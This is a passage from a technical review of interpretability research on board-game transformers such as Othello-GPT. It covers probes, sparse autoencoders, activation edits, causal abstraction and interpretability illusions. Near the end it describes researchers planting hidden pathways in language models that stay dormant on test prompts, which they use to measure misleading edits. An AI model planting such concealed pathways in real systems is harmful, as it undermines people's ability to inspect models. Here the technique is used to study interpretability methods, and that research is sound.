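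The square vectors are better evidence of structure. The labels don't indicate which squares are next to each other, yet about 60% of each square vector's nearest neighbours belong to adjacent squares on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. When Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, the figure fell to 24%, and with randomly filled boards it was 3%. So some of the pattern, but not all of it, comes from the games, where the contents of nearby squares are related.

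Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 99.2% for this kind of probe and 99.4% for a linear one. They also found that the angle between the vectors for "mine" and "yours" changed from 131 to 105 degrees between training runs of equal accuracy. The map $M$ can undo any stretching of the content vectors, so their shape has no fixed meaning. The same is true of the square vectors, so the comparison with random codes is more informative than the layout alone. Lee and colleagues have shown that Othello-GPT's linear directions can be factored into square and content vectors, but they don't claim that the model itself builds the board out of them.

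### Other boards, rules and networks

Mine/yours coding also appears in a smaller version of the game. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained a six-layer network, with activations of 128 numbers, on random games played on a six-by-six board. Linear probes reached 98.0% accuracy with mine/yours labels and 75.5% with black/white labels. A nonlinear probe was at most half a percentage point more accurate than the linear one, so a nonlinear code would describe the stored board only slightly better, if at all. Accuracy peaked at the fifth layer and fell slightly at the sixth.

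Chawla and colleagues trained networks on equal numbers of sequences from Othello and a variant of it, to see whether a network keeps a separate board for each set of rules. They compared the probe directions for the two games by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. One variant has the same legality rule as Othello but flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Its board directions had a similarity of about 0.95 to Othello's in the early and late layers. In another variant, trapped discs disappear from the board and a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs. For that variant, the similarity was about 0.67.

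With the first variant, the directions differ most for squares where the two games are likely to disagree. By the last layer, the chance of disagreement accounts for 95% of the variation in how much the directions differ. The directions for "empty" are nearly the same in both games, as expected, because in both a square stays occupied once someone has played there. The network apparently uses one set of board directions for both games and departs from it where the rules require. Probe directions from one game also work almost as well for editing the other game's board as that game's own directions do.

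In a third experiment, Chawla and colleagues kept the rules the same but scrambled the vocabulary, so that the same move had a different token in each version of Othello. The directions for the two versions had a similarity of 0.03, no higher than chance. Rotating one set to align it as closely as possible with the other raised the similarity to 0.98. The baseline for comparison is 0.68, because a rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough to bring even shuffled directions to that level.

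They also fitted a single rotation to activations from all layers together and tested it on new games. They fed the network a game in one vocabulary, rotated its activations at one layer, and scored its predictions against the correct moves in the other vocabulary. On their scale, a perfect forecast scores 1 and a uniform guess scores 0. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9. The rotation made the predictions nearly perfect at every layer except the last.

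They conclude that the network has learned an abstract structure that doesn't depend on the tokens. The result supports this for the form of the board, but it doesn't show that the two versions share a board, since a similarity of 0.03 means that their directions are almost perpendicular. A network that had learned the same game twice, in separate parts of its activation space, could produce the same result. The variant with fewer flips is much stronger evidence of sharing, because its directions match Othello's without rotation.

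Yuan and Søgaard compared different architectures, some with around seven billion parameters. They wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes, so they used no board labels. They recorded the last-layer activations of two networks on the same games, fitted a linear map from one to the other, and measured how similar the results were. They also fitted maps without specifying which activations were paired. Similarities ranged from 69% to 97%. In illustrations from the two best models, the square with the embedding closest to the predicted move's was next to that move on the board.

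Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger support for a world model than the probe results. It is weaker in one important respect, because the networks they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games their top move was illegal 27% to 38% of the time. Networks that make so many mistakes can't all represent the board accurately, so they may share something simpler, such as the stage of the game or which squares are occupied. The score of 0.68 for shuffled directions also shows that fitting a map can produce high similarity by itself.

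### What methods without labels recover

Nearly all this evidence comes from probes whose labels already contain the board. A sparse autoencoder gets no labels. It learns a large set of directions $d_i$, called features, and rewrites each activation as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, the strengths $f_i(x)$ are never negative, and most of them are zero for any one input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. If the network's own units are single squares, one might expect to find a feature for "c5 is mine" and another for "d4 is empty".

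An early attempt in 2024 used an autoencoder with 1,024 features to look for good detectors of 180 board properties that linear probes could identify. It found just 9, all of which only distinguished empty squares from occupied ones. Using an earlier layer and a modified autoencoder raised the number to 33. The network in that experiment was weaker than the original Othello-GPT, and its top move was illegal about 5% of the time, but another team got very similar results on the original.

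Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and scored them on coverage and reconstruction. Coverage takes the single best feature for each board property and averages those features' F1 scores. Reconstruction rebuilds the board from all the features that, when active, are right about some property at least 95% of the time, even if they miss many cases.

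| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, Othello-GPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, Othello-GPT | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two scores largely explain the early failure. Counting detectors for single squares is close to measuring coverage, which is still mediocre in the best autoencoders, even though their features together contain most of the board state. For example, a feature that is active only when c5 and d5 are both "yours" is a poor detector for c5, because it misses every position where c5 is "yours" but d5 is not. When it is active, however, it gives the contents of both squares.

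An autoencoder's sparsity penalty encourages features that represent groups of discs. If each feature represented one possible state of one square, 64 features would be active in every position, one per square. When certain discs often occur together, one feature for the group can replace several of these and lower the penalty. An autoencoder may therefore learn group features even when the network stores each square separately, so the absence of single-square features is weak evidence about how the network stores the board.

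Board reconstruction scores also depend heavily on the type of autoencoder. Cao and colleagues compared eight types on the same layer of Othello-GPT, choosing versions with roughly 180 to 260 features active at a time, and the scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Since all eight were applied to the same network, a low score can't mean that the board is missing from it.

Zhang tried to explain the features of such autoencoders with short rules about the moves and the board. In the first layer, 35.8% of the features matched a rule almost perfectly, and many of these rules were as simple as "nobody has played on this square". The share was 10.2% in the fifth layer, where linear probes read the board best, and 6.8% in the last layer. Some of the unexplained features may be artefacts of the method. But replacing the original activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions barely reduced the network's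 accuracy, so the features together preserve the information needed to predict moves.

Unlabelled methods may also find properties that nobody had thought to probe for. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, report features for stable discs, those that no later move can flip, mainly in the second to fourth layers. They argue that autoencoders show what each layer contributes more clearly than linear probes do. Their results are less settled than this claim suggests, because the stability features varied between training runs. They also acknowledge that these features may instead respond to simpler arrangements of discs along edges and in corners.

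Features found without labels support the same conclusion as the probes, that the network stores the board as mine/yours rather than black/white. Karvonen and colleagues found that the features they could interpret usually described the board relative to the player about to move. They then measured only positions just before White's move, where "mine" always means white, so that the two sets of labels would match. These methods give less support to the division of the board into 64 separate squares. Probes impose that division because they use one classifier per square, and they would score well whether the network stored each disc separately or stored overlapping groups of discs from which a weighted sum could recover each one.

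## Editing the board inside the model

To test whether the board encoded in the model's activations affects its predictions, researchers edit those activations mid-run to encode a different board, then check whether the predicted moves change to match. The input moves stay the same, so any change in the output must come from the edit.

After the moves d3, c5, b6, White can play b5, c3, d2, e3 or f3. If a researcher edits the activations so that they represent the disc on c5 as white instead of black, b5 is no longer legal on the edited board. But a7 becomes legal, because the black disc on b6 lies between a7 and the white disc on c5. The other four moves remain legal. If the later layers work from the edited board, the model should predict a7 instead of b5 and keep its other predictions.

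### Changing a disc by gradient descent

Li and colleagues ran 2,000 tests of this kind on Othello-GPT. Each test specified a partial game, a square and a new content for that square, so the original board $B$ and the altered board $B'$ differed in one place. They ran the model as far as a chosen layer and took the activation $x$ at the last position, from which the model predicts the next move. They then changed $x$ in small steps until the nonlinear probe reported the altered board:

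$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss, which is low when the probe gives high probability to the contents of $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. Training a probe uses the same loss but changes the probe's weights $\theta$ while the activations stay fixed. After the edit, the researchers let the model compute the next layer, edited that layer's activations the same way, and continued through the last layer.

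They scored the output by comparing the model's $N$ most probable moves with the $N$ legal moves on the altered board. The error is the number of illegal moves among the predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. In the c5 example, a model that ignored the edit would make two errors, by including b5 and leaving out a7. Errors always come in pairs because both lists have $N$ moves, so each illegal move takes the place of a legal one.

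Editing five layers, starting at layer 4, gave the best results. On 1,000 altered boards that legal play can reach, the average error was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without an edit. Because errors come in pairs, the model's predicted moves must have been exactly right in at least 940 of the 1,000 cases. The edits changed the set of legal moves by only 2.12 squares on average, so a low error also requires leaving most predictions unchanged.

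On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The altered board in the c5 example belongs to this group, because Black could only have played b6 by flipping c5. These boards are a harder test. When the altered board is reachable, an edit might only move the activations close to those of another game, which the model could then continue using correlations between moves. No game leads to an unreachable board, so the later layers have to respond to an arrangement of discs that never occurred in training. They could still do this without applying general rules. Only one disc has changed, so most lines on the board resemble ones from training, and local heuristics tied to a few squares could also give the right moves.

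In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post that preceded the paper on mine/yours coding, Nanda warned that gradient descent is powerful and can easily push activations far from anything the model normally computes. Nanda still considered the edits very strong evidence, because the model then computed legal moves for the new board. The loss in the formula supports this view, since it depends only on the board and not on the next move, so the procedure could not directly search for activations that produce the right predictions.

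The activation also encodes the other 63 squares, and an edit might change some of them by accident. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a penalty for such changes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{edited square}} + \beta \sum \mathcal{L}_{\text{other squares}}.$$

They tested ten values of $\beta$, starting the edits at layer 5. The error was 0.22 with no penalty and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with a penalty, showing no clear trend as $\beta$ changed. All of these errors are far below the error without an edit, but their spread suggests that the exact figure of 0.12 depends on the settings.

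### Why one layer was not enough

Li and colleagues edited every layer from the starting layer onwards because they expected later layers to restore the original board. They edited only the last position, so attention still collects information from earlier positions, which reflect the actual game.

In one example, the researchers flipped the disc on c4 at layer 5, but the probe on layer 6 showed its original colour again. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the correction stopped. So the layers partly recompute the board, which can undo an edit.

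Nanda and colleagues also found that their edits changed the predictions only when they edited enough layers, and they suggest two explanations. Information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream may survive the edit, or the model may repair its computation after a disturbance, as other researchers have observed in language models. The results in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* suggest that such a repair is unlikely to use a spare linear copy of the board at the same position, but it could still use earlier positions or information in a nonlinear form.

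According to Li and colleagues, an edit that starts at too early a layer disturbs layers where the board representation is not yet reliable. If the edit starts too late, it changes the probe's output but leaves the model too few layers to compute new moves from the edited board.

### Adding a single direction

Mine/yours coding makes a much simpler edit possible. Nanda first tried reversing one coordinate of the activation. If $d$ is a vector of length 1 that points from "yours" to "mine" for some square, the edit is

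$$x' = x - 2(x \cdot d)\,d,$$

which leaves everything perpendicular to $d$ unchanged. Nanda applied it once, after layer 4, using a probe trained on layer 6, and the predictions changed as intended. That evidence consisted of case studies, and Nanda called it the weakest part of the investigation because the edit was imperfect and needed some tuning. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also replaced the repeated edits with a change at a single layer.

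For a systematic test, Nanda and colleagues added a probe direction to the residual stream at every layer:

$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha p_d,$$

where $p_d$ is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They used the same kind of benchmark and error score as Li and colleagues. The table gives the average error per position, with the earlier gradient edits for comparison.

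| Edit | Without edit | With edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient descent, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Adding a direction to flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Adding a direction to erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Adding a direction after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtracting the "flipped" direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Adding a direction works at least as well as gradient descent, and it is better evidence that the model uses the board the probes found, because the edit is much more constrained. Gradient descent can adjust all 512 numbers separately for each game, while the simpler edit adds the same vector for a given square and content in every game. The simpler edit's success also supports the claim that the model represents the board linearly, since the later layers respond to the directions that the linear probes found.

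Erasing a disc is an especially unusual change because it leaves the board with one disc too few for the number of moves played. If the erased square is a legal move on the altered board, the correct predictions include a move that was already played, which never happens in a real game. When Nanda and colleagues used gradient descent to erase discs, the error was 0.11, compared with 0.02 for adding the "empty" direction.

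Nanda and colleagues also tested the direction that marks which discs the latest move flipped. After d3, c5, b6, subtracting this "flipped" direction for c5 should make the later layers treat that disc as if it were still white, with the same effect on White's moves as before. Across the test positions, this edit removed about 71% of the error, compared with about 96% for the ownership edit. This suggests that the record of flips affects the predictions, but the effect may not be separate from that of ownership. Every disc that has just flipped is also "yours", so the two directions may overlap, in which case subtracting the "flipped" direction partly repeats the ownership edit.

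### Latent saliency maps

If editing a square can change a prediction, editing each square in turn can show which ones matter for that prediction. Li and colleagues used this idea to draw what they call latent saliency maps. They recorded the probability $p_0$ that the model gave to a move, changed the disc on one square $s$ with a gradient edit, and recorded the new probability $p_s$. The saliency of the square is

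$$S_s = p_0 - p_s,$$

so a high value means that the move depends on what the square contains. Ordinary saliency maps assign importance to parts of a model's input, which here would be earlier moves. These maps assign it to squares of the board, which the model never receives.

In the maps for the synthetic model, the squares that make a move legal have high values and nearly all the others have low ones. In the maps for the championship model, the squares needed for legality usually have high values, but so do many others. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since expert players choose moves for strategic reasons that depend on the whole position. This is plausible but hard to check, because there is no exact list of the squares that should matter to a strategic choice. The probes were also less accurate on the championship model, so less precise edits may explain some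 of the extra squares.

The maps can also miss squares that a player would consider part of the move. After d3, c5, b6, White can play d2 and trap the black discs on d3 and d4 against the white disc on d5. Changing d3 or d5 would make the move illegal, but changing d4 to white would not, because d3 would still lie between two white discs. A perfect map would therefore highlight d3 and d5 but not d4, even though the move flips d4.

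A similar problem arises when a move traps discs along more than one line. If c5 were white in this position, White would trap both e4 and d4 by playing e3, and either one would be enough to make the move legal. Changing a single disc could not make it illegal, so all the discs involved could have low saliency. Finding them would require changing several squares at once.

### Editing with another game's probe

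Chawla and colleagues also edited the boards of their two-game networks. They flipped or erased discs by adding a probe vector, multiplied by 5, at all eight layers. The vector came from a probe for either the game in progress or the other game. The other game's vectors worked nearly as well, even for the variant in which trapped discs disappear.

This suggests that the later layers respond to a common set of directions, but also that edits can succeed when the direction is inexact. That variant's directions have a similarity of only about 0.67 to Othello's. Such a vector still has two thirds of its length along the correct direction, and a large multiplier can make up for the shortfall. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may have been stronger than necessary. They didn't fully optimise the multiplier or test the layers separately.

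Chawla and colleagues also used an edit to change which game's rules the network followed. Some lists of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. They trained a probe to estimate which game such a list came from, then added the difference between its directions for the two games to the activations. With Othello and the variant that flips fewer discs, applying the edit at layer 5 made the predictions fit the variant better, but applying it at other layers had little effect. The accuracy of the variant's board probes in later layers barely changed, so the predicted moves can change while the decodable board stays almost the same.

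In the variant with disappearing discs, by contrast, the edit worked in early layers and had essentially no effect at layer 5. It also changed the board, raising the accuracy of that variant's probe from 67.1% to 77.4% on lists of moves legal in both games. Here the edit seems to act before the network has settled on one game's board.

### The limits of edits in a chess model

A larger set of experiments on chess shows how much the result of an edit depends on its details. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million online games. Its vocabulary splits each move into a starting square and a destination. In each test, they tried to remove a piece from the model's board. They found the square the model predicted as most likely to come next and subtracted the probe direction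 for the piece on it.

They measured how much probability the model gave to moves that would be legal without the piece. The total was 41.0% before the edit, because the model's most probable move usually depended on that piece, and 88.8% after it. As a control, they also made edits with random vectors of the same length. The model's most probable move stayed the same after 98.75% of random edits but only 0.05% of probe edits, so the direction of the edit matters, not just its size.

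After the edit, the model still gave 11.2% of its probability to illegal moves on the altered boards, compared with 0.3% for the unedited model on the original boards. The test is also easier than the one in Othello in one respect, because an edit could score well just by suppressing the model's most probable move. Most of the alternatives would remain legal without the piece. Flipping a disc in Othello often requires the model to add a move that was illegal before, as with a7 in the c5 example.

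Several other edits failed. Davis and colleagues replaced the probe vector with the model's own activation from six tokens later in the same game, scaled to the same length. The model then gave 62.0% of its probability to moves legal on the later board and 55.0% to moves legal on the original one. Edits based on sparse autoencoders scored barely above the 41.0% for no edit. Davis and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders' features don't correspond to single pieces on single squares, though they tested only one type of autoencoder.

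The strength of an edit also matters. Davis and colleagues made each vector half as long as the normalised activation. Smaller edits had little effect, and edits more than ten times as strong made the model produce nonsense. A student abstract on chess, *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, reports that edits should shrink exponentially as the move list grows to keep the output valid.

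In a preprint of their paper, Davis and colleagues found that their probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best from layers 3 to 7 and became less effective after that. They infer that by the later layers the model has already used the board to work out its move, so changing the board there has less effect. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where an edit will work. The least successful edits involved black queens on White's back row, where black pawns promote. Promotions are rare in the training data, and most of the unedited model's illegal moves came just after one.

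To edit a model using probes, researchers must also know in advance what they want to change. The rules of a board game give them a complete list of squares and pieces, but Davis and colleagues point out that ordinary language has no such list.

### Sensitivity and use

The Othello edits establish that the board directions influence the model's predictions and are not just a by-product. In well over 900 of 1,000 positions, the edits added the moves that had just become legal to the model's predictions, removed the ones that had become illegal and left the others in place. An arbitrary disturbance might make a legal move less likely, but it would be very unlikely to produce this pattern so consistently.

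A successful edit can't show how much the model relies on those directions in ordinary operation. In the systematic Othello tests, researchers had to impose the altered board at several layers in a row because information from the real game kept restoring the original. Without an edit, that information agrees with the board directions, so the model could be using either or both to make its prediction.

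## What it means for a model to use a representation

A successful edit shows that a network's later layers respond when a researcher changes the board. Concluding that the model relies on the board when nobody interferes takes a longer argument. For one square, such as c5 after the moves d3, c5, b6, it runs as follows:

1. The content of c5 is decodable: a probe can predict it from the activations.
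2. The probe did not compute the content of c5 itself.
3. Editing the content of c5 in the activations changes the predicted moves as the rules require.
4. The edit acts through the path that the model ordinarily takes from its activations to its output.
5. Therefore, the model uses the content of c5.

For Othello-GPT, the first three premises have good support. Linear mine/yours probes reach 99.6% accuracy, a weighted sum is too simple to work out flips, and edits remove nearly all of the error on altered boards. But all three could be true and the conclusion false if the model doesn't use the board. It might ordinarily find legal moves by some other method, and the edit might activate a second mechanism, inactive in ordinary games, that changes the predictions as expected.

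### Inserting a value and removing it

Researchers test sufficiency by inserting a new value and checking whether that change alone is enough to alter the output. To test necessity, they remove the information and see whether the model performs worse.

Adding a representation and removing it can give different results. Suppose two units both switch on when c5 is black, and the model predicts b5 if either of them is on. Switching on one unit in a game where c5 is white is enough to produce b5, but switching off one unit in a game where c5 is black does nothing, because the other is still on. If the model instead required both units, switching one off would remove b5, but switching one on would not add it. So even if a removal has no effect, the model may still use the information, because there may be another copy. Othello-GPT seems to have some redundancy of this kind, because information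 from the real game can undo an edit made at a single layer.

Elazar and colleagues introduced the best-known removal method, amnesic probing, in 2021. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing. Then they ran the rest of the model and measured how much worse its predictions became. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Their model was BERT, which fills in missing words, and the properties were mostly grammatical ones such as part of speech. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much removing the property worsened the model's predictions. The same year, as Sion (2026) notes in *Before the Choice*, Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes can score highly on properties a model doesn't need for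 its task.

In Othello-GPT, deleting two directions for each of the 64 squares would remove 128 of the 512 dimensions. Losing a quarter of the activation space might well worsen the model's predictions whatever those dimensions contained, so it is essential to compare the result with deleting random directions. Deleting the directions for a single square would be more informative. After the moves d3, c5, b6, deleting the directions for c5 should make the model's prediction about b5 less certain, because a move to b5 traps the disc on c5. It should not affect the prediction about f3, which traps only the disc on e4.

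Removal has a further problem, which Kumar, Tan and Sharma analysed in 2022. They proved that a probe is likely to rely partly on other features that are correlated with the property, even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the property $z$ and a correlated feature $q$, and training produces a probe that computes $0.8z + 0.6q$. Deleting that direction leaves only

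$$0.8q - 0.6z.$$

This still depends on the property, and it has also damaged the other feature. A second round of deletion would remove what is left of both. Kumar and colleagues concluded that such methods can fail to remove a property fully and, in the worst case, destroy everything the model needs for its task.

In Othello, the contents of nearby squares are correlated, so a probe for c5 may draw partly on d5. Removing the information the probe finds creates a state that never occurs in a game, a square that is neither mine, yours nor empty. If the model then fails, the cause could be the missing information or the unfamiliar activation.

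### Swapping values between two runs

An interchange intervention avoids the blank square by copying a value from a real run. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, and replaces part of an activation with the value it had on another input, the source. Geiger and colleagues developed this into a test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

Suppose the hypothesis is that networks that add three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, first compute $S = a + b$ and then output $S + c$. The base input is $(1, 2, 3)$ and the source input is $(4, 5, 7)$. If the algorithm runs on the base but takes $S$ from the source, it outputs $9 + 3 = 12$. A network that follows the algorithm should also output 12 when the researcher makes the same swap in whatever part of it stores $S$. The table compares three networks, each with two hidden units and each correct on every ordinary input.

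| Hidden units | Output | Part swapped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ and $c$ | sum of both | first unit | 12 |
| $a$ and $b+c$ | sum of both | first unit | 9 |
| $a$ and $b+c$ | sum of both | second unit | 13 |
| $S+c$ and $S-c$ | first unit | first unit | 16 |
| $S+c$ and $S-c$ | first unit | second unit | 6 |
| $S+c$ and $S-c$ | first unit | direction $(1,1)$ | 12 |

The network with units $a$ and $b+c$ gets every sum right but never computes $a+b$, and swapping either unit gives the wrong result. The last network does compute $a+b$, though no single unit stores it. Its hidden activation is $(6, 0)$ on the base and $(16, 2)$ on the source. Swapping only the component along $(1,1)$ adds 6 to both units, which gives $(12, 6)$ and an output of 12.

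An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that every swap in the network has the same effect as the corresponding swap in the algorithm. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. When they don't know which directions to swap, they can use distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions so that swaps along them have the predicted effects.

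For Othello, the algorithm would compute the board and then derive the legal moves from it. A swap would take the component for c5 from a game where that disc is "mine" and put it into a game where it is "yours". The edits by Li and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues closely resemble this test, but the values they inserted came from a probe rather than from another game.

How much a match reveals about a model depends on the algorithm being matched. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that just returns the answer to the source input. This algorithm is a causal abstraction of any model that returns an answer, so matching it reveals nothing about how the model works.

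### An edit through a dormant direction

Swaps can also succeed through a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input. For an input $x$, the hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

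The first unit varies with the input, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it can't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on an input of 1 and swaps in values from a run on an input of 5.

| Part swapped | Hidden activation | Output |
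|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| direction $(1,1,0)$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap succeeds completely without changing the third unit. The two activations differ along $(1,1,0)$ only because of the first unit, but the swap moves the activation along the whole direction, so it also raises the second unit from 0 to 2. The output rises by 4 because of this second unit, which is inactive on every real input.

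Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". The researchers swapped activations between sentences that mention the two names in opposite orders, to try to make the model answer "John". Their main score is the percentage by which a swap reduces the model's preference for the right name, in log-odds. A score above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

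Distributed alignment search found one direction in the hidden units of a feed-forward step and another in the residual stream. Each direction was then split into a part that affects the next weighted sum and a part that the sum ignores. If the original direction works through a dormant one, the part that affects the sum should do little on its own.

| Part swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
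|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the feed-forward step | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its effective part alone | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its effective part alone | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping activity along the direction in the feed-forward step removed almost half of the preference, although swapping all the step's hidden units slightly strengthened it. Most of the effect disappeared when only the part of the direction that affects the output was kept. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. The structure of the feed-forward step explains the difference. It has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on the output. These dimensions contain plenty of variation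 that a search can combine with a dormant direction.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, object to calling this an "interpretability illusion". They say these are facts about distributed representations that a good method should find. They also apply the splitting test to the third unit of the toy network, which carries the signal. Part of that direction has no effect on the output either. Swapping only the effective part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer.

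The test looks even weaker on the toy case after a further calculation, which is in neither paper. By the same method, the effective part of the dormant direction $(1,1,0)$ gives 2.6, so it keeps more of its effect than the genuine direction does. If the researcher rescales both effective parts to length 1 before swapping, both give 5. The network has a single output, so only one direction in its hidden layer affects that output, and the test can't distinguish between candidates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the toy network are artificial, because rotating its axes makes the dormant combination play the role of the third unit, but they point out that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as a feed-forward step and the residual stream.

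Wu and colleagues also see the GPT-2 result as a failure to find any relevant structure, because the swap changed only 4.2% of answers, while the model solves 91.6% of the sentences. They note that a preference score can be high when behaviour hardly changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference is gone, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this objection by arguing that models often spread a signal over several components. In their view, a component whose swap removes half of the preference is important, because swapping three like it would reliably change the answer.

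Both sides of the dispute over the word "illusion" accept that a swap can have exactly the predicted effect by changing a unit that never changes in ordinary operation. This matters more for the argument about use than whether the word is right. The risk is smaller for Othello-GPT than in the feed-forward step of GPT-2, because researchers edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think such effects are less likely. They also found their directions by predicting the board, not by searching for the directions that changed the output most.

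### Edits outside the ordinary range

In the GPT-2 results, the learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. The effects of swapping an activation's perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. On a task about film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. The remaining directions would then have to contribute about minus two times the effect of replacing the entire input.

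Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to how the directions are trained. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it favours directions whose effect would be partly cancelled by swapping the rest of the activation too. When they trained the directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend copying the whole activation as a reference, because this involves no training and shows what the network itself produces at that point.

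Ordinary probes don't have this training problem, since their training objective doesn't depend on the model's output. But the researchers who edited Othello-GPT chose how strong to make the edit and which layers to apply it to, and they had reason to prefer settings that gave low errors. Adding the same vector at every layer is a particular concern because the additions accumulate, so the total may grow beyond anything that occurs in a real game.

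Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common kinds of edit push activations away from their natural distribution. This can be harmless, for instance if later layers ignore the directions that changed. They also give a worked example of a harmful edit, which resembles the Othello edits in that it adds one fixed vector to every activation.

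In the example, a small circuit chooses class A if any of its three units is active, and class B otherwise. A class A input activates the first or the second unit, but no natural input activates the third, which computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

To turn B into A, the researcher adds the difference between the average activations of the two classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. This changes the class B activation $(0,0,1,0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The third unit now has the value 0.5 and the other two are zero, so the circuit chooses A only because of a unit that is otherwise inactive. Adding the same vector to the other class B activation, $(0,0,1,1)$, also produces A, but it does so by activating the first unit, which is an ordinary route to class A. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both edits as successes and miss this difference.

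Grant and colleagues suggest checking which units an edit activates and projecting the edited activation back onto the range of natural ones. In their example, the projection removes the edit's effect. They also recommend testing an edit in many contexts, because one that looks harmless in some may change the output in others.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measures how often such edits mislead by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behave as before, but edits can activate them. By switching the pathways off, the researchers could tell which successful edits depended on them.

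Measuring how far an edited activation was from natural activations didn't identify the misleading edits. On a task in which the model chooses between "he" and "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the misleading edits were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the sound edits were.

Liu and Chen had more success with later layers. Their test confines each unit in those layers to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's decision disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range. When every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, scores dropped to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also accounts for combinations of units helped in only some of these cases.

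Searching for directions made the problem much worse. On the pronoun task, when a planted pathway involved out-of-range units, it supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes. Without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on out-of-range units. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on them, but only when the researchers had barred the search from the directions that carry the information. These rates don't include unnatural combinations of in-range units, which the test often misses.

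Some Othello edits impose boards that no legal game can reach, so they necessarily produce unnatural combinations of activations. Edits that impose reachable boards are a weaker test of whether the model has learned general rules, but they give stronger evidence about whether the edit works through the model's usual computation, because a researcher can compare the edited run with real games that have the same board.

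### How flexible may the map be?

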